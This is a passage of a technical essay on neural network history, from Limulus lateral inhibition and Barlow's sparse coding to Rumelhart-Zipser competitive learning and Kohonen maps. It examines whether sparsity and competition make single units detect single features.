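# Competitive learning, lateral inhibition and sparse coding as evidence that sparsity puts features in single units

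## What it means for one unit to detect one feature

Competitive learning, lateral inhibition and sparse coding are connected ideas about biological and artificial neural networks. In lateral inhibition, units suppress other units in the same layer. In competitive learning, only the winning unit, or mainly that unit, changes its weights. In a sparse code, few of many units are active for any one input. From the 1950s on, modellers of the visual system made units compete, and many of their networks ended up with units that each responded to something a person could name, such as an edge at a certain angle. Researchers who study modern networks cite these results as a reason to expect that sparse or competing units will each learn to represent one feature. How far the results support that expectation depends on what produced them in each case and on what "one feature per unit" means.

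Given an input, a layer of a network produces a list of numbers. Each number is the activity of one unit; in a brain, the unit is a neuron and its activity might be its firing rate. A feature is a property of the input that the system represents, such as an oriented edge or a word in a given language. If one unit's activity rises whenever a vertical edge is present and stays at zero otherwise, the feature sits in a single unit and is called neuron-aligned. The layer could instead represent the edge as a pattern, with some units more active and others less, while the same units also take part in the patterns for other features. An experimenter recording from one unit at a time would find a clean edge detector in the aligned layer but only units with mixed responses in the other, although both layers represent the edge.

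### The same information at 45 degrees

Two features and two units are enough to show the problem. Let the features have strengths s₁ and s₂. In the aligned code the activities are simply u₁ = s₁ and u₂ = s₂. Rotating that code by 45 degrees gives

v₁ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and v₂ = (s₂ − s₁)/√2.

| Input | Aligned code (u₁, u₂) | Rotated code (v₁, v₂) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Feature 1 alone | 1, 0 | 0.71, −0.71 |
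| Feature 2 alone | 0, 1 | 0.71, 0.71 |
| Both features | 1, 1 | 1.41, 0 |

A linear reader is any later unit that takes a weighted sum of these activities. It can obtain s₁ from the aligned code by giving u₁ a weight of 1 and u₂ a weight of 0, or from the rotated code by computing 0.71v₁ − 0.71v₂. Every weighted sum of the aligned units equals some weighted sum of the rotated units. Foldiak and Endres (2008), in *Sparse coding*, make the point for invertible linear transformations in general. Anything linearly computable from a code remains so after the transformation, though the sparseness of the code may change a great deal. So if a network's features do line up with its units, something other than linear readability caused it.

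A penalty on the number of active units could be the cause, because it distinguishes the aligned code from the rotated one. A penalty on the sum of squared activities does not, since that sum is 1, 1 and 2 for the last three rows of the table in either code. If each feature appears independently in one input out of ten, the aligned code has 0.2 active units on average and the rotated code has 0.37. This result depends on the data, however. If the two features nearly always appear together, the rotated code has fewer active units on average, because a single unit then represents the pair. Perhaps the pair was the real feature all along, but then the statistics of the input determine what counts as a feature, and the penalty only favors the code that matches them.

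Rectification, a rule that activity cannot fall below zero, is another possible cause. Feature 1 alone at strength 2 gives 1.41 and −1.41 in the rotated code, which rectification turns into 1.41 and 0. Both features together at strength 1 also give 1.41 and 0, so the rotated code can no longer distinguish the two cases, although the aligned code still can. A layer with such an operation has a privileged basis, a set of axes that the network's operations treat differently from rotated axes. This is a reason to expect features to lie along those axes.

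### Local, sparse and dense codes

The terms for how many units take part in a code are older than the concern about rotation, and they describe a different property. For units that are either on or off, Foldiak and Endres define the sparseness of a code as the average fraction of units that are on. In a local code, each item has its own unit or small set of units, and no two items share a unit. They compare this to a keyboard with one key per character. In a dense code, about half the units are on for any item, and reading the code requires looking at the whole population. Sparse codes lie between local and dense codes.

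Ten units can represent 10 items in a local code, 45 in a sparse code with exactly two units on for each item, and 2¹⁰, or 1,024, in a dense code. A hundred units can represent 100 items in a local code and 161,700 in a sparse code with exactly three on for each item. Local codes are easy to read and keep memories from interfering with one another, but nothing learned about one item carries over to a similar one. Dense codes are hard to read and allow only one pattern at a time. Foldiak and Endres regard sparse codes as a favourable compromise, but none of the advantages they list requires a single unit to mean anything by itself. Three active units out of a hundred might represent three recognisable parts of a scene, or they might be an arbitrary combination.

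The number of active units also doesn't show whether features are aligned. Spratling and Johnson (2004), in *Neural Coding Strategies and Mechanisms of Competition*, imagine a network with one unit for each letter of the alphabet. When one letter is on the page, one unit is active, and the code is local by the usual test. Adding a second letter activates a second unit and makes the code distributed by that test, even though the network hasn't changed and every unit is still a perfect letter detector. The claim that each unit detects one feature is therefore different from the claim that each input activates one unit, and writers on the subject do not always distinguish them.

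Sparseness has two meanings. Population sparseness is about the fraction of units that are active for one input, and lifetime sparseness is about the fraction of inputs for which one unit is active. If units are either on or off, the first fraction averaged over inputs equals the second averaged over units, but very different codes can share that average. With a hundred units and a hundred inputs, the average is 1 per cent in each of three cases. In the first, each input turns on its own unit. In the second, one input turns on all the units and the other inputs turn on none, so every unit is highly selective, but the layer can only distinguish that one input from the rest. In the third, one unit is on for every input and the others are always off, so every input has a very sparse code, but the layer carries no information about the input. Foldiak and Endres give perfectly correlated units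 as their example of selectivity that fails to produce a sparse code, and they conclude that a sparseness objective must be combined with another requirement. The natural choice is to require that the input can be reconstructed from the code.

### Lateral inhibition in the horseshoe crab

The idea of competition between units came from physiology. The compound eyes of the horseshoe crab, *Limulus*, are made of many small receptor organs called ommatidia. *Inhibition in the Eye of Limulus* (Hartline, Wagner and Ratliff, 1956) showed that each ommatidium acts as a single receptor unit with its own fibre in the optic nerve, and that light on one ommatidium slows the firing of others nearby. This inhibition travels through a plexus of nerve fibres behind the receptors, and it disappeared when the experimenters cut the lateral connections. Each unit did have a feature of sorts, light from one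 direction, but inhibition didn't produce it. The facet and crystalline cone give each ommatidium its own small visual field, as Hartline explained in his 1967 Nobel lecture.

What inhibition does add, Haldan Keffer Hartline and Floyd Ratliff measured in a paper of 1957, which Ratliff later reprinted in the collection *Studies on Excitation and Inhibition in the Retina* (1974). They dissected two strands from the optic nerve, each with a single active fibre, and recorded from both at once. Lit alone, ommatidium A fired 53 impulses in a second and a half and ommatidium B fired 46. Lit together, they fired 43 and 35. The spots of light in that recording also caught about five other ommatidia each, so for the exact law the experimenters coated the eye with black wax and cleared only two facets. Inhibition began once the inhibiting unit fired at 8 or 9 impulses per second. Above that threshold,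 every further impulse per second in A took 0.15 impulse per second away from B, and the coefficient in the other direction was 0.17. A pair of simultaneous equations holds the whole result:

r_A = e_A − K_AB (r_B − r_B⁰)

r_B = e_B − K_BA (r_A − r_A⁰)

Here e is the rate at which a unit fires when lit alone, r is its rate when both are lit, K is the strength of the inhibition, and r⁰ is the threshold. Firing rates cannot be negative, and a unit below its threshold exerts no inhibition. Further papers by Hartline and Ratliff established that inhibition from several neighbours adds up, and that K generally shrinks and r⁰ rises with distance. As long as every unit stays above its threshold, the eye is a linear filter. Its weights are fixed because the equations include no learning rule.

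A row of six units with inputs 10, 10, 10, 20, 20, 20 shows what such a filter does to an edge. Each unit's output is its input minus 0.1 times the input of each neighbour. The last unit on the dark side becomes 10 − 1 − 2 = 7, and the first on the bright side becomes 20 − 1 − 2 = 17. Their outer neighbours become 8 and 16, so the values around the edge are 8, 7, 17, 16. The step at the boundary is 10, although the outer two values differ by only 8. In the crab, the inhibition depends on the neighbours' responses rather than their inputs, so all six values have to be solved for together. With the same coefficient and no thresholds, the four values around the edge are about 8.3, 7.4, 17.6 and 16.4, which form the same pattern.

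Hartline and Ratliff found this accentuation in the living eye in 1959. They moved a light-dark boundary step by step across the eye while recording from one ommatidium. *Application of the SP theory of intelligence* reports that in the control, with all the other ommatidia masked, the receptor fired fast in the light and at a sharply lower rate in the dark. When the neighbours were also exposed, the change in the response at the boundary was more pronounced than the change in the light.

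The inhibition sharpens contrast, but it does not select a feature or turn any unit into an edge detector. The unit with the value 17 would give the same value under a uniform patch of light with an input of 21.25, because it would lose a fifth of its input to two equal neighbours. A reader with access to that unit alone could not tell a border from a slightly brighter wall. All six units are active both before and after the inhibition, and each still responds to light in its own place.

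### From filter to winner

The same equations behave quite differently when the inhibition is strong. Let two rectified units have drives of 1.0 and 0.9, set the thresholds to zero, and let each unit inhibit the other with strength k:

r₁ = max(0, 1.0 − k r₂) and r₂ = max(0, 0.9 − k r₁).

At k = 0.5 the solution is r₁ = 0.73 and r₂ = 0.53. This is still contrast enhancement, because both units stay active and the difference between them has grown from 0.1 to 0.2. At k = 2, suppose both activities start from zero and each moves gradually towards its drive minus the inhibition it receives. Unit 1 rises slightly faster, so it inhibits unit 2 more than unit 2 inhibits it. Its lead widens until the inhibition on unit 2 exceeds 0.9. Unit 2 then falls silent, and unit 1, no longer inhibited, settles at 1.0. Competition that leaves only the most strongly driven unit active is called winner-take-all.

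The change comes at k = 0.9, where the inhibition from a fully active unit 1 just cancels the drive to unit 2. Above about 1.11, the weaker unit can win if it has a head start. At k = 2, a unit 2 that is already firing at 0.9 exerts an inhibition of 1.8 on unit 1, whose drive is only 1.0, and holds it at zero. The result therefore depends on the units starting from rest. Hartline and Ratliff's coefficients for single pairs of ommatidia were around 0.2, far below this range. They did see a dimly lit receptor fall silent beside a bright one, but only while its own drive was below 1.6 impulses per second and its neighbour's was 21.2. This was rectification at the bottom of a graded scale, without runaway competition.

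Strong competition determines how many units are active and, in this example, which ones. It does not determine what a winning unit represents, because the two drives came from outside the competition. Unit 1 would have won in the same way if its drive had come from a vertical edge, a random set of pixels, or a rotated mixture of two features. Spratling and Johnson make a related criticism of a whole class of models. If the lateral weights are strong enough, or if the programmer picks the winner, one unit is active for every stimulus. If the programmer keeps the k most active units, exactly k are active for every stimulus. Such a network cannot respond correctly both to one letter and to two. The designer sets how sparse its code is, so learning determines only what its units represent.

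### Barlow's expectation

The expectation that this content would be recognisable goes back largely to the physiologist Horace Barlow. In *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages* (1961), he asked what the relays between sense organ and cortex are for, and mostly discussed the hypothesis that they reduce redundancy. He defined redundancy as the fraction of a channel's capacity that a message leaves unused, 1 − H/(CT), where H is the average information in a message, T its duration and C the capacity of the channel. On his simplifying assumptions (no noise, and an impulse either present or absent in each short interval), a relay can lower redundancy only by using fewer impulses on average. It should therefore use the outputs with the fewest impulses for the most common inputs and keep those with many impulses for rare ones.

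His worked case has two input fibres, A and B, and two output fibres, X and Y. There are 24 reversible codes that match the four input states to the four output states. Suppose that A and B both fire rarely, and that B hardly ever fires without A. To use the fewest impulses, a code must match the most common input state, silence on both fibres, to silence on both outputs, and the rarest, B without A, to an impulse on both. Whichever way it matches the other two states, one output fibre fires exactly when A and B differ, and the other fires exactly when B fires. As an invented example, suppose that in 1,000 intervals neither input fires in 900, A fires alone in 40, both fire in 59 and B fires alone in 1. The inputs then use 159 impulses and the outputs use 101.

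Here, economy in impulses has given a unit a definite trigger, "A and B differ", and Barlow drew the general lesson that a single impulse would come to correspond to a complex feature of the input. He acknowledged that this is an odd trigger for a cell, since nobody could describe the fibre adequately by its response to either input alone. A code that saves impulses may therefore give a unit a feature that an experimenter would not think to test. Barlow distinguished this redundancy-reduction hypothesis from another, in which relays contain preset detectors for "passwords", stimuli with a fixed significance for the animal, such as the small moving objects at which a frog snaps. Unlike a password detector, which needs no learning, a redundancy-reducing code has to follow the frequencies of past inputs.

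The sensory cortex has vastly more cells than incoming fibres, and with more cells the same information needs fewer impulses. Barlow suggested that perhaps activity in a very few units, or even in a single one, represents everything we sense at any instant. He compared this to a skilled writer, who can evoke a complex scene with about four words a second from a vocabulary of about ten thousand, whereas a brain could choose from a million cells ten times a second. Barlow labelled his speculations "for entertainment only", and the paper doesn't discuss experimental evidence. Later enthusiasts also tended to overlook that sparseness, taken to its limit, works against reusable features in single units. If only one unit is active, it has to stand for the entire scene, so a tiger in that scene has no unit of its own that could fire again in a different scene. Foldiak and Endres prefer a code in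 which each object has a sparse code and a scene is the superposition of several, which makes the whole scene less sparse than its parts.

In 1972, Barlow's *Single Units and Sensation* turned this speculation into five "dogmas" about how the firing of single neurons relates to sensation. The first holds that the interactions between cells are the right level at which to understand nervous function. The second holds that the sensory system is organized to represent the stimulus as completely as possible with the fewest active neurons. This second dogma is very nearly a specification for the sparse coding models of the 1990s, which trade accuracy of reconstruction against activity. In *Redundancy reduction revisited*, Barlow later judged that the original hypothesis was right about the importance of redundancy but had put too much weight on compression and on using few neurons. By then, modellers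 had taken up the expectation that single units will come to detect the features that matter if a code is complete and keeps few units active.

### Three questions for the later results

A match between one unit and one feature can be learned or built in. Each unit in the crab's eye responds to light from one direction because of the eye's lenses. A winner-take-all rule allows only one active unit per input by design, even when learning determines what that unit responds to. For each later model, we need to distinguish the results that training could have changed from those it could not.

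A model with many more units than features has room to give each feature its own unit. When there are fewer units than features, a network that represents all the features must let them overlap, which researchers now call superposition. Barlow's argument assumed many more units than features, since he was thinking of the cortex.

A linear reader can use a rotated code as well as the original, and a penalty on squared activity is the same for both. A penalty on the number of active units, a floor at zero on activity, or competition between individual units can each put the rotated code at a disadvantage, by an amount that depends on how the features occur in the data. Where the rotated code would have worked equally well, features that still line up with single units need another explanation, such as the starting weights, the learning rule or the choice of which units to show.

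## Winner-take-all learning and Kohonen maps, 1973 to 1990

The inhibition in the horseshoe crab's eye has fixed weights, and Barlow described what a good sensory code would achieve but gave no rule by which a network could find one. Von der Malsburg (1973), in *Self-Organization of Orientation Sensitive Cells in the Striate Cortex*, added a learning rule to a network with lateral inhibition. Physiologists had found cells in the primary visual cortex (V1) of cats and monkeys that respond to bars and edges at one orientation, and neighbouring cells tended to prefer similar orientations. The only mechanism then in the literature was that genes specified the wiring. Von der Malsburg wanted to show that cells with random connections could learn these preferences from experience.

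### Orientation cells from random connections

His model cortex is a hexagonal sheet of 169 excitatory and 169 inhibitory cells. An active excitatory cell excites its immediate neighbours and, through the inhibitory cells, suppresses cells further away. These lateral connections never change. Each excitatory cell also receives input from all 19 fibres of a small model retina, through weights that start out random. The stimuli are nine bars of light at different orientations, each of which activates seven fibres.

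After each presentation, the weight between an active fibre and a firing cell grows in proportion to the cell's output. The program then rescales the cell's 19 incoming weights to add up to 2.375 again, so some connections can strengthen only if others weaken. If all 19 weights were equal, at 0.125 each, any seven-fibre bar would give the cell 0.875, just short of the firing threshold of 1, so it would need input from its neighbours to fire. If all the cell's weight were on the seven fibres of one bar, that bar would give it 2.375.

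Von der Malsburg presented the nine bars in up to 100 rounds and sorted the 169 excitatory cells by their responses.

| Response of the cell | Before learning | After 20 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| To no bar | 12 | 43 | 21 |
| To one range of orientations | 87 | 118 | 147 |
| To several separate ranges | 70 | 8 | 1 |

About half the cells already responded to a single range before any learning. Neighbouring bars share fibres, so a randomly connected cell that responds to one bar tends to respond to the next one too. Learning mostly removed the second range from cells that had two. When a cell fires for a bar, the connections that made it fire strengthen and its others weaken, so it fires more strongly for that bar the next time. Inhibition also suppressed a second range in 20 cells where excitation alone would have left it in place, although the inhibitory connections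 were uniform and did not change during learning.

After 100 rounds of training, only 8 cells responded to exactly one of the nine bars, while the largest group, 64 cells, responded to three neighbouring bars. Each bar made many cells fire, in clusters scattered over the sheet.

The cells preferred particular orientations because the stimuli were bars at different orientations. Every fibre reaches every cell, so the network contains no information about where the fibres lie on the retina. As von der Malsburg points out, it matters which bars overlap, but their geometry doesn't. Nine scrambled patterns with the same overlaps would have produced the same responses, but the cells would not have been called orientation detectors.

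### Whether a unit keeps its feature

Kunihiko Fukushima's cognitron, published in 1975, used a similar competition in several layers. A connection from an active unit to a unit in the next layer strengthened only if no neighbor of the receiving unit responded more strongly. After training, units in the last layer responded selectively to particular training patterns.

A rule of this kind can assign a feature to one unit and later reassign it to another. Suppose the inputs are the numbers 0, 5 and 10, one unit is at 2 and another is at 9, and the unit nearer to each input wins and moves halfway to it. The first unit wins input 5 and moves to 3.5. Three presentations of 0 then pull it down to 0.44. When 5 comes again, the second unit is nearer and moves to 7. Three presentations of 10 take it up to 9.63, and the first unit wins the next 5, at a distance of 4.56 against 4.63. If the sequence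 keeps repeating, input 5 alternates between the two units forever, though a third unit at 5 would end the alternation.

In 1976, Stephen Grossberg analysed when competitive learning produces a stable classification. According to a 1985 paper by David Rumelhart and David Zipser, reprinted in *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986), he proved that a network very like theirs finds a perfectly stable classification if the input patterns are sufficiently sparse or if there are enough units. "Sparse" here means that the patterns are thinly scattered, not that few units are active. When neither condition holds, the classification can keep changing. Grossberg's later models, known as adaptive resonance theory, included mechanisms to keep categories stable whatever the order of the inputs.

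The condition matters for any claim about single units because it relates the number of units to the structure of the data. Rumelhart and Zipser mostly studied cases that don't meet it, with many more patterns than units and no perfectly stable classification. Some of their networks still settled into arrangements that rarely changed. Rumelhart and Zipser expected this when the winner's input was much larger than that of the other units, because a small change in the weights would then not change which unit won.

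### Rumelhart and Zipser's rule

Their network has a layer of inputs that are either on or off, and above it one or more pools of units. Each unit has positive weights that add up to 1, with random starting values. For each input pattern, a pool goes through three steps:

1. Each unit adds up its weights on the active inputs.
2. The unit with the largest sum takes the value 1, and all others in the pool take the value 0.
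3. The winner gives up a fraction g of every one of its weights and divides the total equally among the active inputs. The losers keep their weights.

If n inputs are active, and cᵢ is 1 for an active input and 0 for an inactive one, the winner's weight from input i changes by

Δwᵢ = g (cᵢ/n − wᵢ).

The changes add up to zero, so the weights still sum to 1. The weights stop changing on average when each one equals the mean of cᵢ/n over the patterns that the unit wins. If all patterns have the same number of active inputs, the weight from an input is proportional to the probability that the input is on when the unit wins. The weights of a trained unit are an average of the patterns it has won, and this average may be a pattern that never occurs.

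### Letter pairs

In their letter experiments, Rumelhart and Zipser drew pairs of letters as dots on a 7 by 14 grid of input units. The first set of pairs was AA, AB, BA and BB. The network's behaviour is easier to follow if we replace the dots with four inputs, for "A first", "B first", "A second" and "B second", so that each pair activates exactly two inputs.

In a pool of two units with a learning rate g of 0.1, one unit might start with the weights (0.4, 0.1, 0.3, 0.2) and win both AA and AB. Its weights are (0.41, 0.09, 0.32, 0.18) after AA and (0.419, 0.081, 0.288, 0.212) after AB. The weight from "A first" rises both times and the weight from "B first" falls both times, while the two weights for the second letter each reverse direction. If the two pairs are equally common, the unit's weights settle on average at (0.5, 0, 0.25, 0.25). The weights of the other unit, which wins BA and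 BB, settle on average at (0, 0.5, 0.25, 0.25).

| Unit | Sum for AA | Sum for AB | Sum for BA | Sum for BB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (0.5, 0, 0.25, 0.25) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Weights (0, 0.5, 0.25, 0.25) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Each unit wins by a clear margin on the pairs that formed its weights, so the division lasts. The first unit detects "A in first position". Half its weight is on the second letter, but that half adds 0.25 whichever letter is there, so it never affects which unit wins.

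The experiments with dots gave the same result. A pool of two units always became a pair of letter detectors for one position. This was the first position in some runs and the second in others, because both divisions are equally good. The trained units also kept weight on the other position, equal for its two letters. Dots shared by A and B had about twice the weight of dots found in only one of them.

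The units do not separate pairs of matching letters from pairs of different letters, a division that a person might find natural. If one unit won AA and BB and the other won AB and BA, the weights of both would average to (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). Every pair would then give both units a sum of 0.5, and the division would not last. Barlow's economical code gave a fibre this kind of trigger, "A and B differ", but one layer of competing weighted sums can't sustain it here.

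With four units in the pool and the same four pairs, Rumelhart and Zipser found that each unit came to respond to one whole pair. In the four-input version, the unit for AA has the weights (0.5, 0, 0.5, 0). It receives 1 from AA, 0.5 from AB or BA, and nothing from BB. With three units, the same arithmetic allows one unit to detect "A first" while the other two detect the whole pairs BA and BB. The stimuli and the learning rule stay the same, so what a unit detects depends on how many others it competes with.

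In another experiment the inputs were eight letter pairs, with A or B first and A, B, C or D second. A pool of two units divided the pairs by the first letter, and a pool of four divided them by the second. The experimenters' choice of pool size therefore determined which feature got its own units. A letter detector in such a layer is evidence that letters are a good way to divide the inputs into that number of groups. A larger or smaller pool might have no letter detector.

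Similarity between inputs also shapes the groups, but the training set can override it. When two units learned the single letters A, E, B and S, one responded to A and E, which look alike in the dotted font, and the other to B and S. When the experimenters then trained with only the pairs AA, BA, SB and EB, one unit won the pairs starting with A or B and the other won those starting with S or E. The units kept this grouping when the first letter appeared alone. The second letter had acted as a teaching signal, although the learning rule doesn't include one.

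### Dipoles and lines

Besides letters, which fall into separate categories, Rumelhart and Zipser tried inputs that vary continuously. They arranged 16 inputs in a 4 by 4 grid and activated two adjacent inputs at a time, which allows 24 patterns, or dipoles. After 400 presentations, each of two competing units responded to one half of the grid. The border between the halves was usually horizontal or vertical and occasionally diagonal. The network had no access to the grid's layout but could recover it because neighbouring inputs were active together and distant inputs never were.

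After 4,000 presentations, three of the four units responded to compact squares, and the fourth responded to two unconnected patches. The fourth unit, which arose under full winner-take-all competition, resembles what researchers now call a polysemantic neuron, one that responds to several unrelated features. The arrangement was relatively stable, though not quite the most stable possible.

The chapter derives that the most stable arrangement for dipoles minimizes the sum of Bᵢ/Nᵢ, where Nᵢ is the number of patterns that unit i wins and Bᵢ is the number of overlaps between those patterns and patterns that other units win. Short borders (small Bᵢ) and equal shares of the patterns both lower the sum. With two units, the border B is the same for both, and B/N₁ + B/N₂ is lowest when each wins half of the patterns. These units do detect something definite, such as "left half of the grid", but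 the boundary between them comes from the number of units and their random starting weights, not from the data.

The line experiments show that competitive learning can miss a recognisable feature when the patterns that share it are not the ones that overlap. Six horizontal and six vertical lines on a 6 by 6 input grid were presented to a pool of two units, in the hope that one unit would detect "horizontal" and the other "vertical". Instead, each unit won three horizontal and three vertical lines, so knowing which unit won did not help distinguish the two orientations.

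The equilibrium weights explain this. Two parallel lines have no inputs in common, whereas a horizontal and a vertical line always share one of their six. If one unit won all the horizontal lines and the other won all the vertical ones, each would spread its weight evenly over the 36 inputs. Any line would then give both units a sum of 1/6, so neither would have an advantage. In the mixed division, a line gives its own unit a sum of 0.25 and the other unit 0.083. The network can group lines only by the inputs they share, so it doesn't separate them by orientation as a person would.

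Rumelhart and Zipser eventually obtained a unit for "vertical". They doubled the grid and showed a fixed vertical line on the left whenever the line on the right was vertical, and a fixed horizontal line whenever it was horizontal. A network with two units learned to respond only to the fixed lines, and responded randomly without them. With four units, two divided the vertical lines between them and two divided the horizontal ones, and they kept this grouping without the fixed lines. The final network had two pools of four units, followed by a third layer with a pool of two. One of the top units responded to every vertical line and the other to every horizontal one, with or without the fixed lines. Competition produced these detectors, but it needed the fixed lines as labels during training, an extra layer and pools of a suitable size.

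### Units that never win

Because only winners learn, a unit whose starting weights lie far from all the inputs never wins and never changes. Researchers call this a dead unit. In the letter experiments, many dots on the grid were never active. If a unit happened to start with most of its weight on those dots, the other unit would win every input.

Rumelhart and Zipser tried two remedies. In leaky learning, the losers also move towards the input, at a rate about ten times lower than the winner's, so a distant unit gradually reaches the region where the inputs lie and starts to win some of them. The other remedy lowers a unit's threshold whenever it loses and raises it whenever it wins, until every unit wins sometimes. Duane DeSieno's "conscience" mechanism of 1988 similarly handicaps any unit that has recently won more than its share.

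In *Discovering Discrete Distributed Representations with Iterative Competitive Learning* (1990), Mozer added a penalty on the squared difference between each unit's share of wins and an equal share. He reduced its strength to zero during training, since equal use should not be part of the final solution. Requiring equal use can keep a unit from being a pure detector of an important but rare feature. If ten units must each win a tenth of all inputs, and the feature occurs in one input out of a hundred, the unit that wins those inputs must also win nine times as many others.

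Dead units represent nothing, and unless the designer corrects them, the remaining units cover broader groups than they need to. But a strict remedy means the designer has fixed how often each unit is active as well as how many are active at once, and both constraints limit which features a unit can represent.

### Clusters and components

The winning unit in a pool represents the whole input. In the four-unit network, the unit for AA is inactive when the input is AB, although the two pairs share a letter. In the two-unit network, the winner represents "A first", and no active unit represents the second letter. Mozer describes the ordinary algorithm as one that sorts inputs into mutually exclusive clusters. Components, by contrast, can occur together, and a component's unit should be active in every combination that contains it.

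Overlapping patterns also cause a difficulty, which Spratling and Johnson examined in *Pre-integration lateral inhibition enhances unsupervised learning* (2002). One pattern might activate inputs a and b, and another a, b and c. If each unit's weights add up to 1, the unit for ab has a weight of 1/2 on each of its inputs, and the unit for abc has 1/3 on each. The input abc then gives both units a sum of 1, so the winner can only be random.

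An obvious way to represent components is to use several pools, so that one could learn the first letter and another the second. Rumelhart and Zipser noted that nothing ensures that different pools discover different features. They suggested making the pools repel one another but did not pursue the idea. Mozer observed that if one division of the inputs is clearly the best, every pool will find it.

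Mozer's solution was to let the pools compete one after another. In each pool, the unit whose weights are closest to the pool's input wins, and its weights move towards the average of the inputs it wins. The network subtracts the first winner's weights from the input and passes the remainder to the second pool, and so on. The sum of the winners' weights approximates the original input.

His example has four inputs at the corners of a rectangle, (−1, −0.5), (−1, 0.5), (1, −0.5) and (1, 0.5). Two units in the first pool learn (−1, 0) and (1, 0). Subtracting the winning unit's values from each input leaves only (0, −0.5) and (0, 0.5), which the two units of the second pool learn. Each input therefore activates one unit for its horizontal position and one for its vertical position.

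Suppose that the first pool has divided the letter pairs by first letter. The winner for AA and AB has the weights (1, 0, 0.5, 0.5), the average of (1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 1). Subtracting these weights from the inputs leaves (0, 0, 0.5, −0.5) for AA and (0, 0, −0.5, 0.5) for AB. BA and BB leave the same two remainders, so the second pool has only the second letter to represent. Four units in a single pool detect the four whole pairs, but four units in two successive pools detect "A first", "B first", "A second" and "B second", each regardless of the other letter in the pair.

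Mozer tested the method on patches of 8 by 8 pixels from a single photograph, using 80 pools of two units. Each pool contributes one bit, so 48 pools encode a patch at 0.75 bits per pixel. At that rate the reconstruction had a signal-to-noise ratio of 2.146 on a logarithmic scale, against 1.746 for an earlier network with continuous units, trained by backpropagation on the same picture. At 1.25 bits per pixel the ratios were closer, at 2.366 and 2.324. Mozer found, to his dismay, that the method was virtually identical to multistep vector quantization, which engineers already used for data compression.

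These figures measure compression and do not show whether a unit has a recognisable meaning. From the second pool onward, the two units in an optimal pool have weights pointing in exactly opposite directions, so the pool represents one direction in the input and each unit represents one sign. The number of active units is still fixed, so a blank patch and a crowded one both activate 80 units.

Spratling and Johnson removed that restriction by replacing ordinary lateral inhibition, in which an active unit suppresses the output of other units. In their network, an active unit instead weakens the effect that its preferred inputs have on other units, so units with different preferred inputs can be active together. They trained six units on the patterns a, ab, abc, cd, de and def, and in all 25 runs each unit learned one pattern. When they presented the new combination abcd, the units for ab and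 cd responded together, even though abcd overlaps heavily with abc. The input abcdef activated the units for abc and def.

Here single units do act as components, and more than one can win at a time. The test was favourable, however, because the network had exactly as many units as there were patterns and was trained on each pattern by itself, whereas the parts of natural images almost never appear one at a time.

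Williams (1984), in *On Self-Organization in Connectionist Networks*, described a network without competition between units. It had two layers, with learned connections in both directions and no lateral connections. The second layer learned to represent the principal components of the inputs, which are the directions in which they vary most. But individual units did not necessarily correspond to individual components, because any set of perpendicular axes within the same space served equally well. Rotating the code of a winner-take-all layer to different axes would break its rule, because several units would be active instead of one.

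### Kohonen's maps

Swapping the positions of two units in one of Rumelhart and Zipser's pools would change nothing. In von der Malsburg's network, neighbouring cells came to share preferences because they excited one another. Teuvo Kohonen's self-organizing map of 1982 made these shared preferences the central purpose of the network. According to Williams, nearby units in the map excite one another and more distant ones inhibit one another, which confines all activity to a small group of neighbours. Learning then leads nearby units to respond most strongly to similar inputs.

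The usual form of the algorithm replaces the lateral connections with a formula. The unit whose weights are closest to the input x is the winner, c, and every unit i changes its weights by

Δwᵢ = ε h(i, c) (x − wᵢ), where h(i, c) = exp(−d²/2σ²).

Here ε is the learning rate, d is the distance between unit i and the winner on the sheet, and σ is the width of the neighbourhood. Both ε and σ normally shrink during training. As σ approaches zero, h approaches zero for every unit except the winner, and the rule reduces to ordinary competitive learning.

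Suppose five units in a row, one step apart, prefer orientations of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 degrees, and let ε = 0.5 and σ = 1. When a bar at 54 degrees appears, the third unit wins.

| Unit | Preference before | h | Preference after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.14 | 13.0 |
| 2 | 30 | 0.61 | 37.3 |
| 3 (winner) | 50 | 1 | 52.0 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.61 | 65.1 |
| 5 | 90 | 0.14 | 87.6 |

The second unit moves by 7.3 degrees, much further than the winner, because it started further from the input. All five units remain in order and are now closer together around 54 degrees. If such bars are common, more units will end up with preferences near 54 degrees.

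Whether this map puts features in single units depends on what counts as the feature. Williams uses a distinction that Dana Ballard drew in 1981. In a value-unit encoding, each unit stands for one value of a quantity, and its activity represents confidence in that value. In a variable-unit encoding, a single unit stands for the quantity, and its activity is the value. Kohonen's algorithm turns a variable-unit encoding into a value-unit encoding. A unit in the trained row is a reasonable detector of "about 50 degrees", but only the whole row represents orientation. Neighbouring units in the row are partial copies of one another by design.

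The learning rule also limits what a map can represent. Williams points out that each unit's preferred input must settle at a weighted average of its neighbours' preferred inputs. This works well if the inputs are already coordinates, since the average of 30 and 50 degrees is 40 degrees, but it can fail for raw images. In one of his examples, the input has ten positions in a row, and every pattern switches on two adjacent ones. The pattern midway between the one at positions 1 and 2 and the one at positions 5 and 6 occupies positions 3 and 4. The average of those two patterns instead has half-strength activity at positions 1, 2, 5 and 6, and none at 3 and 4. In Williams's simulations of a similar task, the network was very unlikely to form a proper map unless its initial connections were already close to the intended result.

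Klaus Obermayer, Helge Ritter and Klaus Schulten applied Kohonen's method to V1 in 1990. Their inputs varied in orientation as well as in position in the visual field, so the algorithm had to fit more than two dimensions of variation onto a flat sheet. The resulting patterns of orientation preference resembled the maps physiologists had measured in macaques and cats. This is evidence that a rule favouring similar neighbours can account for the layout of the cortex. It is weaker evidence that competition isolates features, because the same rule spreads each orientation over a patch of cells.

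Some recent deep networks are trained to have the same kind of layout. In *TopoLM* (2024), Neil Rathi and colleagues arranged the units in each layer of a language model on a grid and trained the model to predict the next word, with an added term in the training objective that rewards correlated activity in nearby units. The trained model had clusters of units that responded more strongly to sentences than to strings of non-words, and others that preferred nouns or verbs. Recording from one unit in a noun cluster would show a selective response, as recording from a neuron in V1 does. The units around it would respond in much the same way, because the objective rewards correlated activity.

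## Decorrelation and anti-Hebbian learning, 1982 to 1992

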